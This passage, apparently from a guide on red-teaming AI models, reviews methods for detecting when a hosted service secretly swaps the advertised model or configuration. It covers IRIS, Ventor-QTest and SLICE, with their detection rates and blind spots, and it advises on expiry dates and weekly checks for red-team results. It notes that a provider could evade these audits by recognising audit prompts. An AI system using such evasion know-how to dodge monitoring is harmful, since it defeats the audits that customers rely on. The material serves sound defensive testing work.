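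The researchers tested IRIS on simulated mixtures of real replies from 17 models. When 30% of the replies came from a substitute model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average using 80 queries. It raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases with no substitution. The 85% average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that a preliminary check found distinguishable. IRIS reached a 95% detection rate for only about half of all 272 pairs. Many of the difficult pairs were closely related models, such as two from the same family.

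IRIS is designed to be insensitive to small changes in temperature. In one test, it flagged a different model 78% of the time but a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat temperature as out of scope because changing it does not save money for the intermediary. This is a serious gap for a red team, since a change in temperature can alter how often an attack works.

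An alarm does not prove that a provider is dishonest either, because honest providers may store the same model's weights at different levels of precision or run it with different software. When the researchers compared providers that offered the same open model, 14 of 15 pairs gave distinguishable replies. A red-team result from one provider may therefore not hold for another, even when both name the model honestly.

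Some services switch to a worse configuration only occasionally, which an average can hide. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, therefore uses two measures. To measure the average difference, it sends each of several fixed prompts many times, sorts the replies into categories chosen in advance, and calculates how far the category shares are from those of a trusted reference. Sampling error tends to make this distance greater than zero even for an honest service, so the method subtracts the typical distance found in simulated samples from an honest service.

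To detect occasional large differences, the researchers have the service write long sequences in separate runs. They then use the trusted reference to calculate the probability of each token, which shows whether the text is more or less surprising than text the reference would generate. The worst runs reveal intermittent problems. The researchers compared seven hosted routes to DeepSeek models, with 20 long runs on each. Neither measure was much related to accuracy on a set of science questions, but routes with large occasional differences did worse on computer tasks as the tasks gave them more opportunities to go wrong. Seven routes are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern matters to anyone who tests agents over many steps.

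*SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) estimates the share of replies for which a service has replaced the model, using running bets that let the auditor stop at any time. It runs a separate bet against every share from 0% to 100%, in steps of one point. After each reply from the service, it compares that reply with fresh ones from a simulated service that replaces the model at the candidate share. It drops a candidate when the score against it reaches 10, which keeps the chance of ever dropping the true share at or below 10%.

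On real Qwen3 replies with simulated replacement, SLICE ruled out an honest service after a median of 16 queries when the true share of replaced replies was 10%, and after five when it was 30%. A betting version of the IRIS test needed 73 and 21 queries on the same prompt. The two Qwen3 models are unusually easy to tell apart, so other pairs would probably take more queries. Each query to the service also requires ten fresh replies from both the advertised model and the suspected substitute.

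In the same experiment, Cortinovis and colleagues also recalculated the ordinary IRIS interval after every reply, although it is meant for a fixed number of queries. The interval excluded the true share at some point in up to 70% of repetitions, compared with a nominal error rate of 10%.

| Method | Reference needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Replies from a trusted copy of the model and from possible substitutes | Small changes in settings; closely related models |
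| Ventor-QTest | Token probabilities from a trusted copy | Changes outside text generation, such as in tool use |
| SLICE | Fresh replies from the advertised model and the suspected substitute throughout the audit | A third model that the auditor did not consider |

All three methods need only text from the suspect service. They are all vulnerable to a provider that recognises the audit prompts and sends only those to the advertised model. Rewording the prompts or hiding them inside ordinary tasks makes this harder but can't rule it out.

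A customer of a closed model usually has no trusted copy to compare it with, but can compare the service with its own past replies. On the day of the red-team test, the tester can send a few fixed prompts many times each, save the replies, and repeat this every week. This can detect a change but can't identify the model. The prompts should include some attacks, because a new safety filter may leave harmless replies unchanged. Attacks that worked about half the time are good choices because their success rates can rise or fall. Repeated weekly checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of one, an unchanged service has a 93% chance of causing at least one in a year, so the tester needs a stricter threshold or a running bet.

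### How long a result stays valid

A red-team result describes one configuration under the attacks that existed at the time. Either can change, so the report should include an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate the result sooner.

| Event | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version | The whole test |
| New system prompt, filter, tool or sampling setting | The paired prompts, then fresh attacks on whatever changed |
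| Alarm from the weekly check | The paired prompts, then the whole test if their success rates have moved |
| A new kind of attack becomes public | That attack, on all goals |
| New users or uses | Tests of any new strata, with new weights for the old ones |
| New judge or success criteria | Scoring of the saved replies, with no new attempts |
| More failures in use than the test predicted | A sample of recent real inputs, to find what the test left out |

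The expiry date protects against changes that nobody notices. Suppose a provider makes unannounced changes at random, four times a year on average. The chance that the tested system is still in use is 72% after one month and 37% after three. A team can estimate the frequency of changes from its weekly checks and set the date accordingly. Even a system that never changes needs an expiry date, because attackers keep developing new methods. For a product that can do serious harm, it makes sense to repeat the search for new attacks more often than the rest of the test, since old prompts don't test methods developed after they were written.
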